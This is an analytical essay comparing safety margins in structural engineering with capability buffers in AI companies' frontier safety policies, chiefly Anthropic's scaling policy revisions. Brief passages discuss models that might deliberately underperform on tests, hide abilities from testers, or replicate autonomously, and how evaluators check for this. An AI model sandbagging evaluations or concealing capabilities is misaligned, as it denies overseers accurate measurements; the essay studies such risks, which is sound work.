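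The British government set up a committee under Alec Merrison to write interim design rules. After considering them, the environment secretary, Peter Walker, partly closed 42 bridges and delayed 61 others. He told Parliament that the risk to bridges in service was slight and that the restrictions were a precaution until engineers had checked the designs (Hansard, 1971). Restricting traffic immediately restored some of the margin by reducing the load while engineers worked out whether to strengthen the steel.

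### A failure nobody had calculated

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for the deck drawing energy from the wind as it moved.

Moisseiff had good theoretical reasons for making the deck light. Earlier engineers had given suspension bridges deep trusses to keep the roadway stiff. By the 1930s designers had a better theory of how the weight and tension of the main cables steady a bridge, which implied that much of this stiffness was unnecessary. An early design for Tacoma had trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, for a deck 39 feet wide with a span of 2,800 feet.

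The new theory was right about steady loads, but the deep trusses had also prevented the deck from twisting. On 7 November the deck of the Tacoma bridge began to twist from side to side. Each twist changed the airflow over the deck in a way that made the next twist larger. This continued until the hangers broke about an hour later.

More data on wind and steel would have made matters worse, because a reliability index covers only the failures included in the calculation. If Moisseiff had collected a century of wind records and tested every batch of steel, the scatter in load and strength would have fallen and the reliability index for steady wind would have risen. He could then have justified an even lighter deck.

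The bridge's deck had risen and fallen in waves since its construction, and drivers called the bridge Galloping Gertie. The movement was a warning of sorts, and engineers were studying it and trying to reduce it. But four months of waves had done no serious damage, which was easy to take as reassurance. The twisting was a different motion, and the earlier waves had not shown whether the bridge could withstand it. Wind had also wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but the profession had stopped treating that danger as relevant to modern bridges.

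### A hidden reserve in concrete

A margin may protect against something its designers never intended it to cover. *Size Effect Hidden in Excessive Dead Load Factor* (Bažant and Frangopol, 2002) identifies an example in the American concrete code.

Concrete beams can fail in shear when a diagonal crack opens near a support. Builders often add steel loops, called shear reinforcement, to hold such cracks together. Without the loops, a deep beam is weaker per square inch of cross-section than a shallow one, which engineers call the *size effect*. This happens because a crack in a larger beam releases more stored energy as it grows, so it takes less stress to extend it.

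For decades the basic American formula ignored size. Engineers had fitted it mostly to small beams, because large ones are expensive to make and break. In 1967 the Canadian engineer Gaspar Kani published tests on deeper beams under the title *How Safe Are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?* The American Concrete Institute finally added a correction in 2019, for members with little or no shear reinforcement:

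size factor = √(2 / (1 + d/10)), up to a maximum of 1

Here d is the depth in inches, measured down to the main reinforcing steel. The factor is 1 for a beam 10 inches deep, 0.63 at 40 inches and 0.47 at 80 inches. Under the old rule, the 80-inch beam's calculated shear strength was thus about twice the corrected value, so an intended safety factor of 1.8 would be about 0.85. In practice the shortfall was usually smaller, since the old formula tended to underestimate the strength of small beams.

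The dead load factor made up part of the difference. The old factor of 1.4 was higher than the uncertainty in a structure's own weight required. Large members carry mostly their own weight, so the excess gave them more extra strength than it gave small ones. Bažant and Frangopol pointed out that this protection was crude, because it was the same for kinds of failure with very different size effects. But they thought it would be dangerous to lower the factor without also adding rules for size.

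In the year their paper appeared, the concrete committee cut the dead load factor to 1.2 without adding a general size rule for shear. It also lowered the resistance factor for shear, which limited the danger. The overall safety factor for shear stayed at about 1.73 where dead load was three times live load, and rose from 1.91 to 2.00 where live load was three times dead load. Heavy members therefore kept their old margin, and the increase went to members that carry mostly live load, which are often smaller. The committee did not add such a rule for another 17 years, although Kani had already found the problem and Canadian and European codes had rules for it.

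Calibration alone would probably not have found the problem. Bažant and Frangopol showed that a reliability-based code can also hide a size effect, because its calculated reliability rises with the share of dead load. A related paper, *Effect of Size on Safety Factors and Strength of Quasibrittle Structures*, argues that for materials such as concrete, which crack gradually before they break, the distribution of possible strengths changes shape as a structure grows. It approaches a bell curve for a very small structure and has a longer tail of weak results for a very large one. If the acceptable chance of failure is 1 in 10 million, the corresponding strength can be about twice as far below the average for the large structure as for the small one, even when both have the same average and scatter. Two members with the same reliability index may therefore differ greatly in safety.

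Part of the de la Concorde overpass in Laval, near Montreal, collapsed on 30 September 2006, killing five people. A thick slab had failed in shear, and it had no shear reinforcement where it broke. A public inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including badly placed steel, poor concrete and gradual deterioration. The design had met the code of its time, but the commissioners wanted later codes to require shear reinforcement in thick slabs.

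Engineers designed the overpass in the late 1960s under Canadian rules, so the 2002 change to the American rules played no part in its collapse. The size effect was not the only cause. The case shows how little reserve strength a thick slab without shear reinforcement has when something else goes wrong, and that such a slab can stand for 36 years before it collapses. The evidence that a calibrated code can remove a hidden reserve comes from tests and calculations, and there is no well-established example of a collapse caused by removing one.

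### Mistakes outside the statistics

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods hung from the roof and ran through the upper walkway down to the lower one. A nut under each beam of the upper walkway supported that walkway only. During construction, the builders replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one. The connections at the upper beams then carried both walkways, which doubled their load.

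The National Bureau of Standards found that the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required, and that the connection as built had about 30%. The engineers who approved the change had not checked it properly, and no reasonable safety factor would have covered an error of that size.

Errors like this appear to cause most structural failures. In 1976 the Swiss engineers Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider reviewed about 800 cases of structural damage and attributed most of them to human error. The exact share depends on how investigators classify the cases, because after a collapse they can nearly always find someone who should have known better. Szlapka's latticing, for example, could count as a mistake or as a gap in the profession's knowledge. Even so, many of the failures investigators study involve mistakes that the reliability index leaves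 out.

Calculated failure rates can also be too high. Some existing short bridges have a calculated failure rate of 6 in 100 per member, according to ASPIRE, yet engineers do not consider them unsafe. As in buildings, neighbouring members may share the load. Engineers therefore cannot use a low rate of actual collapses to confirm the calculated rate.

Reducing a structure's safety margin can make it less able to survive a mistake, even if the reliability index stays the same. In the earlier example, better data and manufacturing cut the required strength from 2.12 to 1.57 times the average load while the index stayed at 3. The table shows the calculated chance of failure before and after that reduction, assuming one beam in 200 contains an error that weakens it by 30%.

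| | Ratio 2.12, scatter 0.25 | Ratio 1.57, scatter 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam without an error | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| Beam with the error | 1 in 17 | 1 in 4 |
| All beams together | 1 in 610 | 1 in 370 |

The figures for errors are invented, but the effect is general. A wide margin chosen to cover scatter also protects against moderate mistakes, and reducing the margin weakens that protection even if the smaller margin still covers the scatter. A committee could compensate by spending part of the savings on inspection and independent checks.

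More refined design rules may cause new mistakes. One practitioner, writing in STRUCTURE magazine, argues that modern codes are so complicated that less experienced designers find it harder to tell whether a result makes sense, but gives no figures to support this. If this is right, some of the knowledge that allowed smaller safety factors has also made errors harder to catch.

### Heger's objection to the new steel rules

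The American structural engineer Frank Heger made the clearest challenge to a calibrated reduction in structural margins. In *Proposed AISC LRFD Design Criteria* (1980), he welcomed the new method for steel as logical and noted that it had a real statistical basis, unlike the factors for concrete. But he worried that some of the statistics left out important uncertainty about dead load and snow.

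Thirteen years later, in *Public Safety—Is It Compromised by New LRFD Design Standards?*, Heger (1993) calculated that typical steel beams were significantly less reliable under the 1986 rules than under the old ones. The official commentary had denied any such reduction. He also wrote that failure investigations and reviews of other engineers' designs showed dead loads varying by more than the factor of 1.2 allowed. He recommended that a joint committee of practising engineers develop new factors, and that interim factors restore the older level of safety.

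The paper drew several replies. In *Calibration of Current Factors in LRFD for Steel*, Rosowsky, Hassan and Kumar (1994) reviewed the original calculations and found that the code writers had assumed a fairly consistent reliability index of about 2.6 for steel beams. The old rules had given very uneven safety under different combinations of load. The three researchers accepted that engineers might need better ways to estimate dead load, but thought that simply raising the factor could make designs too conservative.

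Heger was right that many beams lost margin, especially those that carry mostly dead load, though his critics were right that the old margin had no consistent basis. The code writers had accepted a reliability index below the 1980 target of 3.0, and whether that was reasonable depends largely on the dead load data.

Underestimating dead load can greatly raise a structure's calculated chance of failure. Using the 1980 study's figures in the reliability formula, a beam with dead load three times its live load has an index of about 2.5. If real dead loads averaged 15% above the design value instead of 5%, with a scatter of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the index would drop to about 1.8, and the calculated chance of failure would rise from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 27. The 15% and 0.15 are only illustrative, but the Quebec designers got dead load wrong by 18%, also after arguing that it justified higher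 stresses. Better estimates of weight would address this problem more directly than a larger factor on every structure, as Rosowsky and his colleagues suggested.

Investigators have not traced any wave of collapses to the new steel factors. The closest case was the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles in January 1994, which cracked welded joints in more than a hundred steel-framed buildings. None of those frames collapsed, and the causes were brittle welds and poor joint details, which the load factors did not address. The profession had accepted the newer level of safety by 2005, when the steel institute put the old and new methods into one specification. According to Galambos (2006), the institute set the older method's safety factor to match the newer method where live load is three times dead load.

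The absence of collapses suggests that the new rules were not grossly unsafe, but it is weak evidence about a change of this size. When the index falls from 2.8 to 2.5, a member's calculated chance of failure over 50 years rises from about 1 in 390 to 1 in 160. Actual failure rates are much lower, and mistakes cause most failures, so such an increase would be hard to detect. Many engineers also kept using the old method for years after 1986, which delayed any test of the new one.

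### Success read as proof

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, a study of the major failures of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. These failures came 32, 28 and 33 years apart, and the Milford Haven collapse followed 30 years later, in 1970.

Sibly and Walker thought each failure came late in the life of a type of bridge. The first designers of a new type know they are taking a risk, so they study it carefully and leave generous margins. Their successors see that the bridges stand up, make them longer or lighter, and gradually treat the method as routine. Eventually an effect that was negligible in the early bridges becomes the main danger. The American engineer Henry Petroski popularised this account and suggested that 30 years is about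 the time it takes one generation of engineers to replace another. He expected another major failure around 2000. In June 2000, London's Millennium Footbridge closed two days after opening because pedestrians made it sway, though it was never close to collapse.

The regular interval between the five bridge failures is probably an accident of selection. With only five bridges, a different choice would give different gaps. Four other collapses do not fit the pattern. The Angers suspension bridge in France fell in 1850, killing more than 200 soldiers. The Ashtabula bridge in Ohio fell in 1876, the centre span of the second Quebec Bridge in 1916 and the Silver Bridge on the Ohio River in 1967. The five also leave out the types of bridge that engineers made longer and lighter for decades without a disaster, so they cannot show how often growing confidence leads to collapse.

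The account of how engineers become overconfident has better support than the timetable. The Quebec inquiry's commissioners examined the designer's work in detail and concluded that reliance on past success had replaced analysis. Moisseiff, too, extended a series of suspension bridges that had become steadily more slender and had all stood. The success of each bridge was good evidence that a similar one would stand, but weaker evidence that a longer or lighter one would.

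### Checks before reducing a margin

These failures suggest several checks for anyone considering a smaller margin, including the AI manager who wants to move a trigger from 50 to 70.

- Write down the range of cases that the evidence covers, and where the new case lies. If it lies outside, test at the new scale or keep the old margin. The Quebec commissioners thought engineers could build a safe bridge of that span, but with considerably more steel than better knowledge would have required.

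- Ask specialists in other fields what else the margin protects against. Bažant and Frangopol wanted experts in fracture and reliability to settle the dead load factor together, since neither group could see the whole problem. The manager's 30 points may also be covering weak elicitation, slow retesting and a poor estimate of where the danger begins.

- Compare several methods of calculation. If they differ as much as the latticing formulas did, the margin has to cover the disagreement between them as well as the scatter in the data.

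- Assume a plausible mistake, such as a 30% loss of strength, and calculate what remains after the reduction. Two designs with the same reliability index can give very different answers.

- Set dates for replacing early estimates with measurements, while a correction is still cheap. At Quebec the useful date was early 1905, about a year before Cooper learned the true weight.

- Decide in advance which unexpected signs will stop the work, and give the authority to stop it to someone who does not answer to the people proposing the reduction. The inspector at Quebec could measure the bent rib, but he had to travel to New York to persuade Cooper that it mattered.

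## The buffers in AI scaling policies and why they changed

Anthropic put a number on its safety buffer in September 2023 and withdrew the number thirteen months later. It has revised its policy seven more times since. Engineers who lowered a safety factor usually argued that they knew more than their predecessors. Anthropic sometimes argued this too, but more often it said that it could not measure what the old rule required, that the rule took too much effort, or that rivals might not follow it.

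### The 2023 scheme

Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

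Anthropic's staff had to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through training, and every three months. The compute rule covered larger training runs, while the three-month rule covered improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in tools, which can make an existing model more capable. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute, wider than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue while staff ran them.

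Anthropic feared an ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, but it stated the buffer as an amount of training, which caused trouble later. To know that a test left a sixfold buffer, staff had to predict how well a model trained with six times the effective compute would perform, and a score on the current model does not give that prediction.

Anthropic's tests also accounted for what a thief could do with a stolen model. Because a thief could cheaply train away the model's refusals, the company counted any ability that someone could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model could therefore reach ASL-3 even if it refused dangerous requests.

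If a model triggered a test and the next level's protections against theft were ready, staff switched them on and carried on training. Otherwise they paused and investigated, and the next step depended on what they found:

- If the test had been too cautious, staff could replace it and amend the policy.
- If the model was close to the feared level, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined the level after it and put the missing protections in place.
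- If the model had already passed the level, staff had to lock down access to it at once, and senior managers would consider deleting it.

Under a separate rule, if a model Anthropic was already selling turned out to be stronger than its tests had suggested, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

The clause on cautious tests covered only those that were "overly conservative", which Anthropic defined as leaving a buffer of more than six times. Staff could therefore use it to shrink an oversized buffer to its intended width, but no further. Under this rule, the manager who wants to move a trigger from 50 to 70 would have to show that the present 30 points are more than a sixfold buffer and that 10 points would still be enough.

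The board of directors had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the board's members. Anthropic expected that more dangerous levels might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a wider buffer. It also foresaw substantially loosening the policy in an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was close to causing a global catastrophe.

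### October 2024: the number disappears

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the shortfalls. In one unnamed domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions because their techniques could not produce confident predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

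The new policy contained no figure for the buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how wide it should be. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and to estimate informally how further training and research would change its performance. They could also choose their own tests, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and a fixed test might miss a new danger or trigger too early.

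Dropping the figure was more honest than keeping one that nobody had measured, but it also removed the standard for judging the tests. Under the old rule, a reviewer could ask for evidence that a test triggered six times too early and object if there was none, roughly as Anthropic's own review did. After the change, a reviewer could only ask whether "sufficiently far" seemed right. Anthropic could instead have kept a deliberately wide default buffer until its predictions improved. The Quebec commissioners similarly thought a safe bridge would have needed extra steel to make up for what engineers did not know.

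Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after missing a deadline. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and said the delay had let staff improve their elicitation. A three-day delay matters little, and the company could have kept the shorter interval despite it.

The change to the autonomous replication threshold looks most like an engineer's reduction, since Anthropic said it now understood the threat better. In 2023, the threshold was set at success on half of a list of tasks. Anthropic wrote at the time that a model that reached it was unlikely to survive in the real world or get past even simple security. The main concern was that someone might steal the model. Anthropic's later judgement that this ability did not require ASL-3 protection was therefore close to what it had believed when it set the threshold. It described the original threshold as a stopgap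 while it learned more about the danger, which seems fair.

Some of the October changes added protection. Anthropic created a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, because AI might then advance faster than the company could test for other dangers. It also began requiring written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, with criticism from inside the company and advice from outside experts.

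### 2025: safeguards without proof of danger

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so the company would have known what to look for next. In March 2025, Anthropic replaced this requirement with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in tidy groups, so defining complete levels in advance added needless complexity. That may be true, but Anthropic can meet the new commitment without writing any new tests.

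Two months later the ASL-3 rules applied for the first time. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude more kinds of insider. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for it, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model.

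A precaution of this kind works as a safety buffer without a number. Under the 2023 scheme, a test result triggered the safeguards, but in May 2025, doubt about the results was enough to trigger them. Safeguards start earlier when testers can rule out less, so the buffer tends to widen when knowledge is poor and narrow when it improves. The reliability index has the same property, since more scatter requires more strength.

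The precaution is also weaker than the index in one respect, because the size of its buffer depends on how readily the testers admit they are unsure, and nobody outside can measure that. A team under pressure to release a model can decide a doubtful case in the model's favour without changing the policy.

Uncertainty about a model's risk can also become permanent. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, stronger models are available. When every new model falls into what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", the rule keeps the existing safeguards on but doesn't indicate when to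 add stronger ones.

Anthropic developed classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, and found that it could run the whole ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, which made it fairly easy to be cautious. The company expected the next levels to be much harder. The research organisation RAND had designed one security standard to stop the most capable states, and said that meeting it was not yet possible.

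### February 2026: risk reports replace fixed levels

By early 2026, Anthropic faced the same difficulty in assessing AI research capabilities. On 10 February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of junior researchers, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". When it released the previous Opus model, Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Here too, Anthropic responded to weak measurement by doing more than its threshold required.

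Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, giving three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, which weakened its case for governments and other companies to act too. Second, political priorities had shifted from safety rules to competitiveness and growth. Third, it might not be able to meet the requirements at higher levels on its own. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

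Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans in the current text to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even a well-funded and well-staffed attacker would be unlikely to defeat, probably with much stronger security against theft. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

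The 2023 buffer lay between a test result and a feared ability. The two columns of the new policy show another gap, between the safeguards a company intends to have and those it believes would keep the risk reliably low. This is a shortfall in safeguards, and setting the trigger cautiously does not make up for it.

Anthropic also narrowed its promise to pause, which, as GovAI notes, originally covered both development and deployment. An appendix to the new policy sets out two situations in which Anthropic will delay a highly capable model. While it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a similar model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits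 that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic can now also argue that its models add little to a risk that others impose anyway, an argument it rejected in 2023. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals and what it has done to press for regulation. It has promised to say when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if its own share is small.

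Every three to six months, a risk report must now cover what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about models pursuing harmful goals into eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong abilities they could hide from testers, and the report lists the possibility that this is wrong among its limitations. A structured argument can use evidence that no single test captures, but it is harder to compare across reports than a score and a trigger.

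Anthropic no longer ties its assessments to a fourfold rise in effective compute, as it did in 2024. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already covered. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both requirements depend on Anthropic first judging that the model is different enough. The old rule required an assessment without that judgement, although compute could be a poor measure of danger.

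### The newest version

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Most of the revisions after February dealt with definitions and procedure. In April Anthropic stated more plainly that it could still pause in any circumstances it chose, and gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has had important information redacted.

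That threshold has changed the most. A model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also meet it, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

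In July Anthropic also decided that steady progress does not meet the threshold even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help, because such a trend might well continue at the same pace instead of speeding up. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it means that a large contribution from AI could fall below the threshold as long as something else held progress back.

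The threshold applies when Anthropic observes a doubling or *expects* one, so the company can act on a forecast before the change appears in its results. This is useful because, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. Anthropic used this provision in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. It has not yet written such warning triggers for this danger.

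More changes are likely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from safeguards for particular models.

### Google and OpenAI

In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" tests with a buffer wide enough to cover the time between rounds, but did not specify the buffer's size. Google's 2026 framework keeps the idea of a buffer in its "marginally earlier" alert thresholds.

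Google names a buffer and explains its purpose, so a reviewer can compare the alert threshold with how much models have recently improved between two rounds of testing. But "marginally" is a weak commitment on its own, and if models improve quickly, a marginal gap could vanish before the next round.

In its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's or Google's. The April 2025 version relies on "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level and should be examined more closely. These resemble warning triggers, but OpenAI does not say how far below the dangerous level they should be.

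Some of OpenAI's margin comes from having two capability levels, High and Critical, because work on safeguards for High should begin well before a model reaches Critical. This margin helps only with Critical, because there is no level below High to catch a model that passes High unnoticed.

In practice, OpenAI has also taken precautions without conclusive evidence. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, it restricted Astra based on preliminary evidence. Both decisions resemble Anthropic's precaution of May 2025.

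None of the three companies now publishes a numerical buffer. Google mentions a gap but doesn't specify its size, Anthropic asks for a strong argument, and OpenAI has an early indicator but doesn't state how far it is from the threshold. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025, three from other companies had no capability thresholds, so they had no point from which to measure a buffer.

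### What drove each change

The table sorts the main changes by the reason the company gave. All are Anthropic's except the one from April 2025. The table leaves out the thresholds that Anthropic added in October 2024 and March 2025, because Anthropic added those in response to new dangers.

| Date | Change | Main driver | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sixfold buffer dropped | Inability to measure | Looser |
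| October 2024 | Fixed tests replaced by a case that the model is far enough from danger | Inability to measure | Unclear |
| October 2024 | Longest interval between tests raised from three months to six | Cost in staff time | Looser |
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication threshold made a checkpoint | Evidence of lower danger | Looser |
| March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Cost in added complexity | Looser |
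| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Competitors | Looser |
| May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Evidence of lower danger | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards activated without proof that the model needed them | Inability to measure | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Sabotage reports promised for more capable models | Inability to measure | Tighter |
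| February 2026 | Fixed safeguards for future levels replaced by risk reports | Inability to measure | Unclear |
| February 2026 | General promise to pause replaced by conditional ones | Competitors | Looser |
| May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Revised view of the threat | Disputed |
| July 2026 | Steady progress excluded from the automated-research threshold | Revised view of the threat | Looser |

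Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic also cited the difficulty of measurement and the cost of higher safeguards as reasons for the February 2026 rewrite, and it said the automated-research threshold had proved hard to put into practice. The two changes credited to lower danger were based on evidence only in a loose sense. For both, Anthropic argued about how harm would come about but did not report a new measurement, such as the test results a steel committee might present.

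The buffers changed most often because companies could not measure what they needed to, but Anthropic responded to this problem in opposite ways. It removed the number from its policy in 2024 because it could not measure its buffer, then added safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out dangerous abilities. Only the 2025 response follows from the engineers' reasoning that more uncertainty calls for more margin. Anthropic may well have kept an equally wide gap in practice after October 2024, but the policy no longer required it to.

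OpenAI attached conditions to its clause on competitors. Before adjusting its requirements, it must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can adjust its requirements, but the least careful developer can still influence what a more careful one requires of itself.

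### The charge of convenience

Critics have objected most to the timing of the changes. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that the company had quietly lowered the security requirement days earlier so that it could meet the standard.

Anthropic argued that theft was the lesser danger, partly because few employees could carry it out. That is plausible for the weapons threat, but it does not answer the complaint. Anthropic could have made the same argument at any time in the previous year, but made it eight days before the requirement took effect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company would have met the original standard. If it had published the change earlier, or reported any shortfall against the old wording, readers could have judged for themselves.

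The timing of other changes fits the same pattern. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval after missing a deadline, and removed the buffer figure after staff found that some tests could not support it. It rewrote the policy in 2026, before reaching the levels whose requirements it doubted it could meet. This timing does not show bad faith, since people also discover that a rule is bad by trying to apply it. American engineers cut the safety factor for steel beams after using it for thirteen years, although their committee was not seeking approval for a building of its own.

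The larger complaint is that Anthropic can rewrite its promise to pause when it comes under commercial pressure, though people had valued the policy as a way for the company to bind itself before that pressure arrived. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never claimed the promise was fixed. It called the policy a living document from the start and set out how it would amend it. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic also warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and the added risk from Anthropic's own models was small.

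Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped the promise based on a forecast about competitors, which deserves the same scrutiny as a forecast about a model's abilities.

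*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives some reason to think that rivals might follow a company that paused. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt responsible practices because recruits and customers reward them, and says the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead. If so, a leading company that paused would lose less influence than the defence of version 3.0 implies. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he now argues for slowing down, and Anthropic has since paused the release of its most advanced models.

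Anthropic can also point to costly decisions it has made. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away firms controlled by China. This is fair evidence that Anthropic doesn't always choose what is convenient. It is weaker evidence that a particular revision was sound, because a company can make expensive decisions for safety and still revise a rule to make it easier to meet.

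Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a position between the two sides. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks Anthropic's faults look fixable if safety mostly requires careful operation, but if the technical problems are much harder, a company can be better than its rivals and still fall well short.

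Anthropic's newer rules address part of the complaint. The company says it will try not to lower its published safety goals merely because it failed to reach them, and it records every revision of the policy in a public log. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

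## Working out how large an AI buffer must be

None of the three companies publishes a figure for its buffer, so anyone judging a buffer has to work out its size from its parts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists these parts. It belongs to a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, developers who follow the code must include a "safety margin" when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that tests fail to draw out, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that someone bypasses or switches off. Developers decide how large the margin should be.

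### Measuring the four parts

A model can improve after a test because the developer trains it further, or because someone finds a better way to use it. A developer can measure the effect of training by running the same test at several points in a training run and seeing how much the score rises with each doubling of effective compute. It can measure the effect of better use by using today's tools and prompts to retest a model it tested a year ago. Last year's buffer had to cover the rise in that model's score. The Code already calls for light tests at points set by time, training computation or the tools a model can use, so a developer that follows it will collect much of this data.

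To estimate under-elicitation, the developer can give a second team more time and money and ask it to beat the first team's score on the same model. The gap between the scores is a minimum estimate, since the second team may also miss something. A model might also hold back on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to read through the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. Such checks address a specific worry, but they don't show how many points a better team would have added.

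Past accuracy is the easiest part to measure, if someone wrote the forecasts down. The Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than their current ones, and to explain their assumptions. Suppose a developer makes 20 such forecasts, each with a range that it expects to be right 95% of the time. It should miss about once. If it misses four times, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because ranges as reliable as claimed would produce four or more misses in only about one of every 60 sets of 20 forecasts. Four misses in 20 suggests that the ranges are right 80% of the time, and the developer should make them about 50% wider.

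Recent forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times faster by November 2026. They now think AI has sped progress up by about that much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI). These are only two forecasts, but both were too low, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error when setting a buffer.

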